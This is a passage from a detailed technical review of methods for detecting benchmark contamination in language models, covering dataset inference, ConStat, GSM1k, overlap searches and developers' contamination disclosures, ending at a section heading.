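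| Group | Training splits the model saw | Training splits it did not see | Held-out splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 of 16 | – | 0 of 16 |
| OLMo 2 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Medical models | 4 of 14 | – | 0 of 14 |
| Polish models | 4 of 15 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 33 |
| Total | 23 of 48 | 14 of 24 | 0 of 72 |

In this study, a flag on a training split was almost no help in deciding whether the model had trained on it. The method flagged 48% of the training splits that the models had seen and 58% of those they had not. The two groups contain different datasets, so the gap does not show that exposure makes a flag less likely. The method's good overall record comes from the 72 held-out splits, none of which it flagged.

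Those 72 results are hard to interpret because Zarzecki and colleagues do not state what the comparison set was when the held-out split was the suspect set. They may have swapped the two splits. If so, the comparison set was sometimes text the model had trained on, which breaks the method's main requirement. The standard version of the test should also have found the same difference between the splits after a swap, because its regression can give a score either sign, but the p-values for the GSM8K test questions were 0.99, 0.83 and 0.35.

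The other possibility is that the study compared two parts of the held-out split with each other. That would explain the large p-values, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, too few for the 1,000 texts per side that the study describes. If the two parts were random, the 72 correct results show only that the test finds no difference where there is none, and they are not evidence of how it performs under distribution shift.

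Even then, a cut-off of 0.1 should produce about seven false positives in 72 clean cases. The main results show none, though the appendix has two p-values below the cut-off, 0.05 and 0.07. The way the researchers combined runs may explain this. They describe averaging the p-values of three runs for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and using the same statistical test for LLM Dataset Inference. The average of three independent p-values from clean data falls below 0.1 only about 0.45% of the time. Runs on the same model and dataset are not fully independent, so the true rate is probably higher, but it is still below the 10% that the cut-off implies. Averaging would also have made the test somewhat less able to detect real exposure.

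### How far the results carry over

Zarzecki and colleagues ran the detectors with default settings and acknowledge that tuning them for each task might have helped. The default results are arguably the relevant ones for an outside auditor, since tuning requires cases with known answers. Using only four of the 52 membership scores is a more serious limitation, because an auditor could easily use them all. The missed detections may therefore make LLM Dataset Inference look weaker than it is. Using all the scores is less likely to remove the false positives, because more scores also give the regression more ways to pick up a difference between two splits.

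The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the detectors behave on the largest current models. CoDeC's scores dropped between OLMo 2 1B and 13B, which is a reason for caution about larger models. The datasets are mostly mathematics, question answering and general knowledge. All except the Polish data are in English, and none requires long free-form answers.

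### Was Gemma 3 trained on GSM8K?

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested eight models whose training data is not fully public: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and two of Meta's Llama 3.2. The 335 cases exclude these models because the right answers are unknown. LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC showed signs that most of the models had been exposed to the training splits of GSM8K, MMLU or DROP. Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. The researchers inferred that Google had probably not trained Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training set.

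Every model received the same questions, so a difference in wording between the two GSM8K splits cannot by itself explain why only one family was not flagged. LLM Dataset Inference had also detected these questions in all three OLMo 2 models.

But the low CoDeC scores add very little, because OLMo 2 13B scored only 18% after repeated training on the same questions. The lack of a flag from LLM Dataset Inference is also weak evidence, since that test missed 25 of the 48 known exposures in the study. Its three successes on GSM8K were with models that had seen the questions late in training and had also been trained on reworded copies and with further reinforcement learning. A few copies early in Gemma 3's training would have left a much fainter trace. The study also includes no model known to be clean on GSM8K, so it is unclear whether the test would have correctly left one unflagged.

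The results fit the conclusion that Gemma 3 probably did not have the kind of heavy, late exposure to the questions that OLMo 2 had, but they do not make it likely that Gemma 3 never saw them. Even if they did, that would apply only to the public training questions, and Gemma 3 could still have seen the test questions that determine its published score.

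## Comparing scores on old and new questions

An auditor can also look directly for an inflated score instead of traces of training. If a model does much better on a public benchmark than on new questions of the same kind, recall may explain the difference. This comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed commercial models, and it estimates the inflation in points. The new questions serve as the comparison set, and the distribution shift that matters most is a difference in difficulty between them and the benchmark.

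### How harder questions imitate contamination

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 old questions and 74% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the 6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But comparison models score 78% on the old set and 73% on the new one, which suggests that the new questions are harder. The first model's score fell only 1 point more than theirs, which is well within the margin of error.

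An easier new set would hide inflation. If the comparison models rose from 78% on the old questions to 81% on the new ones and the audited model stayed at 80%, the audited model would have lost 3 points relative to them even though its own score didn't drop.

The shared drop also varies with a model's ability. Statisticians often measure difficulty on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. A downward shift of 0.25 on this scale lowers a model's accuracy from 50% to about 44%, but a stronger model's only from 90% to about 87.5%. An auditor therefore can't subtract the same number of percentage points from every model's drop.

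A lower score on new questions can be mistaken for evidence of contamination when the new questions are harder. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 long programming tasks written from scratch. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* took this as a hint that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, potentially contaminated benchmarks. But many other models also scored in the teens or single digits on DeepSWE, and a weaker model can fail every task in a much harder set without ever having seen the easier one.

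### ConStat step by step

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) replaces the fixed subtraction with a curve fitted to other models. It defines contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high relative to other models and does not carry over to similar questions. A model can meet this definition without any exposure to the test questions, for example if its developer picked the version that happened to do best on the benchmark.

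1. The auditor chooses reference models and a reference benchmark, and scores every model on both benchmarks. The paper used 20 models plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. The auditor sorts the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately and pairs them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on.
3. A smooth curve H through these pairs converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original one.
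4. The estimated inflation of the audited model M is δ = S_original(M) − H(S_reference(M)).
5. The auditor redraws the reference models and the questions at random, with replacement, and recomputes δ many times. The spread of the results gives a lower bound for δ and a p-value for the hypothesis that there is no inflation.

To continue the example, suppose four reference models score 42, 58, 73 and 88 on the new questions and 50, 65, 78 and 90 on the old ones. The audited model's new score of 74 falls between those of the third and fourth models. A straight line between those two models' results gives an expected old score of 78.8. The audited model's actual old score is 80, so δ is 80 − 78.8 = 1.2 points.

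The choice of reference benchmark determines which of three kinds of contamination the test looks for.

| Kind | Reference benchmark | Meaning of a large δ |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New questions of the same kind | The score does not carry over to new questions |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | The score does not carry over to another test of the skill |

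To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure how much this inflated their scores. Using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat detected 60 of 61 contaminated models (98%). The best of five tests that look for traces of contamination detected 71%, even with a cut-off tuned on the clean half. ConStat's estimates of the inflation also correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.94).

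Most of these models had scores inflated by far more than an auditor would expect to see, up to 79 points on GSM8K. The one model that ConStat missed had gained 6.5 points, although ConStat detected another that had gained 6.3.

Rewording the questions was a weaker test. A Llama 2 model trained on reworded GSM8K questions gained 50 points, but the syntax-specific estimate was −7. This test detects contamination by a lower score on new wordings, and the model did at least as well on those as on the original wording.

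### The Phi models and GSM8K

ConStat's largest estimates of score inflation among its own reference models were 39 points for Phi-2 and 19 points for Phi-3-mini, both on GSM8K, with 95% lower bounds of 31 and 10. Both estimates were of benchmark-specific inflation, measured against MathQA, another set of mathematical word problems. Neither model had significant inflation on reworded or new GSM8K questions.

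Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused this. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but their MathQA test required it to answer immediately with the letter of an option. The Phi models are small and their training focused on reasoning, so they lose more than other models when they can't write out the steps. Five of the six StableLM 2 models showed similar effects of 17 to 49 points.

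A fitted curve can correct for a difference in difficulty between two benchmarks only if models of equal ability find the second one equally hard. If its format suits some of those models better, a 39-point effect with a very small p-value can appear even when no model has seen the test data.

### When the reference models are a poor guide

The reference models may have trained on the benchmark too, in which case the difficulty correction also subtracts the effect of contamination they share with the audited model. In the worked example, suppose exposure had added 3 points to the reference models' 78%. Without it, their score would have dropped by 2 points instead of 5, and the audited model's drop after the correction would be 4 points instead of 1.

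Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and found five cases of sample-specific inflation, of 3 to 8 points. They removed Mistral 7B from the reference set but kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B, to avoid raising the false positive rate. They argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a reader who wants to know what a model can do needs the absolute score.

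Reliability also depends on the audited model's ability. In a simulation with only five reference models, all much stronger than the audited one, p-values were unreliable unless the random guesser was included to anchor the low end of the curve. The high end has no such anchor, so the curve has to be extrapolated for a model stronger than every reference model. When scores are near 100%, there is also little room for a gap to appear.

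### GSM1k: a new copy of an old benchmark

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on the GSM8K benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the problems without help from language models. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer.

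People could barely tell the new problems from the old ones, picking out the one new problem among five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder for humans.

The evidence that the new questions were no harder for models is weaker. One check used GPT-2, which is too old to have seen GSM8K, but its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is a slightly better control. Its training data, the Pile, is also older than GSM8K, and it scored 3.6% on the old set and 2.5% on the new one. With a different prompt, it scored 4.9% and 3.0%, a statistically significant gap even though Pythia can't have seen the questions.

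The table shows the old score minus the new one, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Chat | 6B | 8.0 | 34B | 3.5 |
| Phi | Phi-2 | 6.3 | Phi-3-medium, 4k version | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B | 6.2 | 70B | 1.4 |
| Xwin-Math | 7B | 6.0 | 70B | 3.4 |
| Mistral | 7B | 2.7 | Large | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 2.5 | 70B | 0.8 |
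| Gemma | 2B | 1.5 | 7B | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 0.9 | Opus | −2.2 |

For most of these models, the 95% margin of error is 2 to 4 points, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. Two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process had gaps of 2.0 and 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues rely more on patterns within model families, and conclude that scores for the Phi and Mistral families are systematically inflated, while frontier models show little sign of inflation.

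In most model families, the gap between scores on old and new questions shrinks as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues think that stronger models can solve new problems of this kind even if they trained on the old ones. Slightly harder new questions would produce the same pattern, because a model scoring near 90% would lose fewer points on them than one scoring near 50%.

Comparing models with similar scores removes this problem. Among models that scored 78% to 81% on GSM8K, the gap was 4.0 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.5 for Mistral Medium, but −0.1 for Gemini Pro and −2.2 for Claude 3 Opus. All of them answered the same questions, so a shared change in difficulty can't explain why their gaps differ.

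The gap between scores on old and new questions depends partly on the prompt. The main results used prompts with worked examples from GSM8K's training questions. With examples from elsewhere, the gap fell from 6.2 to 2.3 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but rose from 0.5 to 3.5 for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and from −3.1 to 6.4 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

GSM1k and ConStat also give different results for individual models. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, ConStat estimated 8.3 points of sample-specific inflation, while the GSM1k gap is 2.7 points and not significant. For Phi-2, GSM1k found a clear gap, but ConStat found no significant sample-specific inflation. GSM1k used questions written by people, and ConStat used questions from GPT-4 Turbo. An auditor with only one set would not know how much the result depended on the source of the questions.

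A real gap can have causes other than exposure to the test questions. Models that gave the GSM8K test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral model trained with synthetic feedback on its solution steps had a gap of 7.2 points but gave the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K examples, had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers may also inflate scores by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by choosing model versions based on their benchmark scores.

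### Fresh questions in 2025 and 2026

Competitions produce new questions and human results every year. Balunovic and colleagues used the human results to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If a model matches the same percentile of human contestants in both years, its score should change by as much as the score at that percentile. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

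Using human contestants as the reference avoids the problem of contaminated reference models, because people can't have trained on a leaked corpus. But people and models may find different problems hard. With 30 problems a year, the choice of problems alone can also give the difference between old and new scores a standard error of up to about 13 points. An excess of 10 to 20 points for one model is therefore weak evidence of contamination, while 40 is hard to dismiss. Anand used the new exam's problems as clean controls, but eight of them already existed online in similar form.

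*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) checked whether scores on the 2025 AIME became inflated once the problems were public. It predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score, then compared models released before and after the exam. Among the 90 models compared, those released after the exam scored slightly higher relative to their predictions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). If the later models had also memorized more of MATH-500, their predicted scores would be too high and the test would miss some inflation.

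Results from an Indian engineering entrance exam are similarly hard to interpret. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared scores on questions from 2019–2024 with scores on the May 2025 exam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 dropped by 4 to 5 points, while open models gained 0.2 to 1.9. The open models scored about 30 points lower than the frontier models, so they are a poor guide to how the frontier models' scores should change, and the 5 or 6 points of inflation suggested by the comparison are uncertain. With a sample of 190 questions, the margin of error is also more than 5 points at 80% accuracy.

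Some benchmarks now renew their questions monthly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes ArXivMath, which takes questions from new research papers. The paper reports that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are almost always very consistent. The method of choosing questions became stricter in August 2026, so only later editions are comparable.

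| Model | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4% | −1.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 79.8% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 83.0% | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 38.3% | −7.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 45.7% | −18.5 |

All five scores fell, which suggests that the new edition is harder. Kimi's drop stands out, but each edition has only about 50 questions, so the standard error of the change is about 10 points. After subtracting a shared drop of around 4 points, the rest of Kimi's drop is about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to justify an accusation of contamination.

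Auditors can also edit existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But the edits may also have made the tasks harder, and measuring that effect would require a model known to be uncontaminated. Because the two drops differ by only 2.5 points, added difficulty could account for most of both.

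The same paper also adjusted a score by marking wrong every test question that a model had recited. After answering a GSM8K question, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued by writing out other test questions with their answers. It recited 80% of the test set this way, and the adjustment cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%.

This adjusted score probably understates what a model that had not trained on the questions would get, because the model could have solved many of the recited questions anyway. The published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the recited questions correctly and 86% of the rest. If it had not trained on the rest and they were equally hard, exposure would have added only about 5 points to the score, not 74. But it may well have trained on the rest too, without reciting them, so the true effect could be much larger.

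### LeakScale: the same questions with and without exposure

All these comparisons use different questions or different wordings, so differences in difficulty can affect the scores. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this by comparing two models on the same question when only one of them has seen its answer.

He created 2,048 task families, each containing three versions of one task. The model must choose which of four values completes a database query or a short Python program. A private list links each task's key to the correct value. The link can't be worked out from the task, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

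For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a fixed model. Adapter A's training data included the answers for one half of the families, and adapter B's included the answers for the other half. Every family has an exposed score and an unexposed score. The average difference between the two scores is the effect of exposure, and it cannot come from one set of questions being easier.

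The last three columns give this effect in percentage points for the original tasks, reworded tasks, and tasks with renamed tables or fields.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
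| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, which is strong evidence that exposure caused the higher scores. The results also confirm that rewording is a weak test. An auditor who compared Gemma's scores on the original and reworded SQL tasks would see a drop of about 0.4 points and miss nearly all of the 10.7-point gain.

That persistence is partly a result of the design, because the reworded tasks keep the same key and the same four values. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such key. In the Hubble experiments, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the originals.

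The size of the effect is harder to generalize to real models. Singh repeated each training record 32 times, in two formats, during fine-tuning. Even so, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points over guessing corresponds to knowing only about 4% to 14% of the answers. The gain also depends on settings that he fixed separately for each model and language, including adapter strength and output randomness. He trained only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

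In real pretraining, a question may appear only once or twice among trillions of tokens, and any gain from seeing it may fade before training ends. The model may also be able to solve the question without having seen it, in which case exposure would help less. Singh describes his result as the effect of one controlled kind of later training, not the average effect of contamination from the web.

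## Searching the training data and what developers report

Unlike most outside auditors, a developer can search the training data directly. The usual method is an overlap search, which looks for runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters (n-grams) that a benchmark item shares with the training data.

1. The developer usually normalizes both texts, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation.
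2. The developer cuts the item into overlapping runs. An item of L words has L − n + 1 runs of n words.
3. A program scans the training data and records which runs occur there.
4. A rule turns the matches into a verdict. It may flag an item after a single match, or only if a score exceeds a threshold. A common score is the share of the item's words that lie inside matching runs.

Developers then either remove the matching documents before training or report the model's score with and without the flagged items.

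### A stock phrase and a small edit

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of" in the Pile. The phrase comes from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and they took the match as a sign that the corpus contains LSAT questions or similar ones. But a 60-word question could contain this phrase and have nothing else that matches the training data, so the match does not show that any particular question is there.

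Suppose the training data contain a copy of a 20-word question with only the tenth word changed. A good search should flag this question but not the one with the stock phrase.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, 2024) and Zhang and colleagues describe the rules that developers have used. The table applies five of these rules to the two questions, assuming one token per word and an average of 4.5 letters per word.

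| Model | What counts as a match | Stock phrase | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One shared run of n words, with n between 8 and 13 | Flagged | Flagged if n is 10 or less |
| PaLM | More than 70% of the item's 8-word runs | Passed (11%) | Missed (38%) |
| GPT-4 | One of three random 50-character pieces | Flagged about 8% of the time | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 | Share of tokens in matching 8-token runs, with a threshold for each benchmark | Flagged if the threshold is below 22% | Flagged if the threshold is below 95% |
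| Apple Intelligence | One shared run of 4 to 13 tokens, unless the run is very common | Flagged unless the phrase is very common | Flagged if n is 10 or less |

PaLM's rule misses the edited copy because one changed word breaks all eight of the runs that contain it, out of 13.

All five rules miss a thorough paraphrase. "A farmer has 48 apples and gives a third of them to a friend. How many are left?" could appear in the training data as "How many apples remain if a farmer starts with 48 and hands a friend one third?" The answer is the same, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row, and a translation might share only the number.

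### Corpus size and item length

The same matching rule flags more benchmark items as the training data grow. A phrase that occurs on average once per trillion tokens has about a 26% chance of appearing in 300 billion tokens but is almost certain to appear in 15 trillion. Some of the new matches will be real copies, but a rule that needs only one match will also produce more false positives.

Longer items are more likely to match unrelated text by chance. If each 8-word run had a 0.1% chance of such a match, and the runs were independent, about 4% of 50-word items would have a match, compared with 39% of 500-word items. GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in DROP, where a match with an item's Wikipedia passage is enough to flag the item even if its question never leaked.

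Short items are easier to miss, since an item with fewer than n words can't match at all. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports that an early version of the developers' search handled DROP's short questions incorrectly. They then matched questions, answers and passages separately, using the answers and passages as supporting evidence when a question was short or edited.

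Public quotations cause false positives at any match length. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred model, describes a search that matched 111,089 lines of training data. Of these, 95,400 (86%) matched only text that the developers considered uninformative, such as Quranic verses, sayings of the Prophet and standard instructions. One such item matched 11,485 documents. The developers removed only the other 15,689 lines. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes preventing some of these matches by filtering out boilerplate and exam instructions before the search and ignoring any 13-word run that also occurs in the benchmark's training split.

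### Thresholds judged by score gains

No answer key says how much overlap makes an item contaminated. Singh and colleagues therefore judged each rule by whether models do better on the items it flags. Their measure is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged items. If the rule flags a share f of the items, and the model scores a on those and c on the rest, the estimated gain is

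gain = f × (a − c)

When 40% of the items are flagged and a model scores 75% on those and 60% on the rest, the gain is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points.

They tested four rules on 13 benchmarks with four Llama 1 and three Pythia models, for a total of 91 combinations. For each combination, they chose the threshold at which the gain was most significant. With each of three rules, based on those for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2, they found significant gains in 33 to 37 combinations. With a new rule that counts only the longest matching run, they found significant gains in 54, and only with this rule did they find any on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP.

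The longest matching run is more informative than the total share of matching words because it doesn't add together fragments from unrelated documents. If a 60-word item contains three 12-word stock phrases from three different web pages, 60% of its words lie in matching runs, but the longest run covers only 20%.

Small values of n worked best. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, raising n from 8 to 10 cut the share of items with any match from 67.9% to 33.8%, but the largest Llama model had gained from many of the items no longer matched. Requiring a run to appear several times in the training data also missed items with real gains. The best thresholds were between 4% and 40%, far below PaLM's 70%. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too much of it.

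For the largest Llama model, the estimated gains from contamination reached 18 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. These estimates may be too high. Questions that overlap with web text may be easier, which would produce a gain without contamination. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They also chose the most significant threshold using the same data that they used to estimate the gains, which tends to exaggerate the estimates.

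The method can also miss exposure. With the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of a benchmark such as GSM8K matched the training data, but the Pythia models showed no gain. Singh and colleagues count those matches as false positives, but note that the models may have seen the questions and been unable to use them.

### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, developers can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for pairs with high cosine similarity. But different mathematics problems on the same topic can also have similar embeddings. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested this search on 16 open mathematics corpora and six benchmarks. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals (88%) were different problems from the benchmark problems they matched. No threshold up to 0.98 reached the target of 90% precision.

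NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses n-grams and embeddings only to shortlist pairs of texts. A language model then classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or merely similar in style. To measure the model's errors, NVIDIA made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks and mixed them with a similar number of unrelated texts from the same fields. The model detected 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which contains command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged one unrelated text.

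Even that low false positive rate matters when nearly all the data are clean. The 20,671 samples that NVIDIA removed were about 0.09% of its post-training data, so the pipeline checked roughly 23 million samples. At one false flag per 10,000 samples, about 2,300 of the removals, or 11%, would be mistakes. The true number could be much lower because most training samples resemble the benchmarks less than the test texts did, but the false positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on one error.

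Embedding a whole pretraining corpus is also a lot of work. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) analyzed Olmo 3's open data by embedding all of the fine-tuning data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data. A paraphrase that occurs ten times in the pretraining data has about a 10% chance of appearing in such a sample.

For programming benchmarks, an exact search for task identifiers can miss shared tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found no identifiers shared between its training tasks and SWE-bench Verified, but notes that this proves little because its three sources of training tasks name them differently, so the same task would have a different identifier. It therefore also compared code repositories. Of the benchmark's 12 repositories, only Flask appeared in the training data, and the two Flask tasks there were different from the one in the benchmark.

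### What open developers report

| Source | Data searched | Rule | Errors or effects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Post-training data | N-grams and embeddings, then an AI judge | Rates of missed copies and false flags |
| *Olmo 3* | Mid-training and long-context data | Sampled n-grams, then a closer look around each match | Scores with and without the contaminated data |
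| *Jais 3* | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning data | Text matches, then review | Share of matched lines that were uninformative |

The Olmo 3 developers focused their search on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end. They found complete validation and test splits in existing public datasets, including FLAN, whose training examples are benchmark questions inserted into templates.

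They then compared two training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with the contaminated data and one without. Removing the data substantially lowered scores on DROP, the reading test SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of flagged and unflagged items, because both models answer the same questions. But the developers had also removed matches with the benchmarks' training splits, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so some of the decline may come from losing legitimate practice material.

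All of GSM8K had leaked into the training data, yet the model trained without the leaked copies scored higher on it. This is probably because the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test, as the developers of another open model had already suggested. An overlap search would have flagged GSM8K as fully contaminated, even though the leak did not raise the score.

### What closed developers report

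Zhang and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine models had open training data or a published overlap analysis. Google's analysis of Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't count because its method lacked detail. The other 20 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, had no analysis.

According to Singh and colleagues, Google measured the effect of contamination by fine-tuning two earlier Gemini models on web pages that contained extracts from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. This raised the Pro model's score by 4.9 points and the larger Ultra model's by 8.2. The experiment shows how much concentrated exposure could raise scores, but not how much of HellaSwag was in the original training data.

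Anthropic now publishes more than it did in 2024. According to an online summary of the contamination analysis in its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removes benchmark items from its training data, using image fingerprints to find copied pictures, but accepts that some leakage is inevitable. For SWE-bench, another Claude model compares each of the tested model's solutions with the known human fix and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized it. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce do not.

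*Section 6*, a summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, says that the SWE-bench results held up at every cut-off for this probability, and that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. The SWE-bench check can help detect copied solutions but could miss other kinds of recall. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a task needed an extra parameter, and it could have used that detail in code it had not copied.

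### The evidence on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and because many of the tests were faulty. It had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that belonged to a different problem.

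These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model is unlikely to guess the name of an unmentioned function, but it can pass if it has memorized the fix. An unexposed model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved the other 418 would score 83.6%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. GPT-5 could have given away the answer in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

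Those examples differ in strength. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the fix had added, which checks for a missing password as well as a missing username, although the description mentions only the username. Opus 4.5 recited a code comment word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment. Because the comment was in the public repository before the fix, reciting it is clearer evidence of exposure to the old code than to the solution.

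OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, and it does not report testing the same questioning on fixes that the models could not have seen. The published cases support its claim that all three models had seen some of the tasks or solutions, but they do not show the extent of the contamination or the method's false positive rate.

Other developers still use the benchmark. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reported a score of 71.1% for NVIDIA's model. OpenAI initially found rarer and milder contamination in its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

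### The case for disclosure

In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) called for researchers to measure contamination for each benchmark and to flag papers whose conclusions it undermines. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish a score on a public test should also publish overlap figures or the training data, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals.

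Developers have understandable reasons to withhold their training data. It is expensive to assemble, competitors could copy the selection, and it may include copyrighted or personal text. Overlap figures reveal far less. Zhang and colleagues propose that an outside group publish the test questions and a search program. Each developer would run the program on its private data and return only the matches for each question. The outside group would then calculate the published figures, so every developer's results would follow the same rule. Even the matches could reveal something a developer wants to hide, since a match with a benchmark that quotes novels may show that a particular book was in the data.

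The proposal has had limited success. Writer, a company that makes language models for businesses, ran the program and found some overlap in 13 of 27 test sets. Alibaba published an analysis and Apple clarified its own after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. But few developers adopted the common procedure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives. Without a shared rule, a developer can also report less contamination by choosing a rule that detects less of it.

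A benchmark's creators can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the page out of training data, but copies of the questions often omit it. Tests run by outsiders can catch extreme cases but cannot show that a model is uncontaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found the text of 98.2% of HumanEval's questions in the outputs of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, compared with 78.0% for MiMo-V2.5-Base and 18.9% to 22.0% for two other base models.

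Disclosure would still depend on developers knowing what they trained on and describing it accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and replaced the public test scores with results from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

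## How much an audit result should change one's belief

An audit may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the test had too little power to detect exposure. A reader who doesn't know the test's power can't tell which. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes how an auditor can estimate that power before running the test.

### The smallest share an audit can detect

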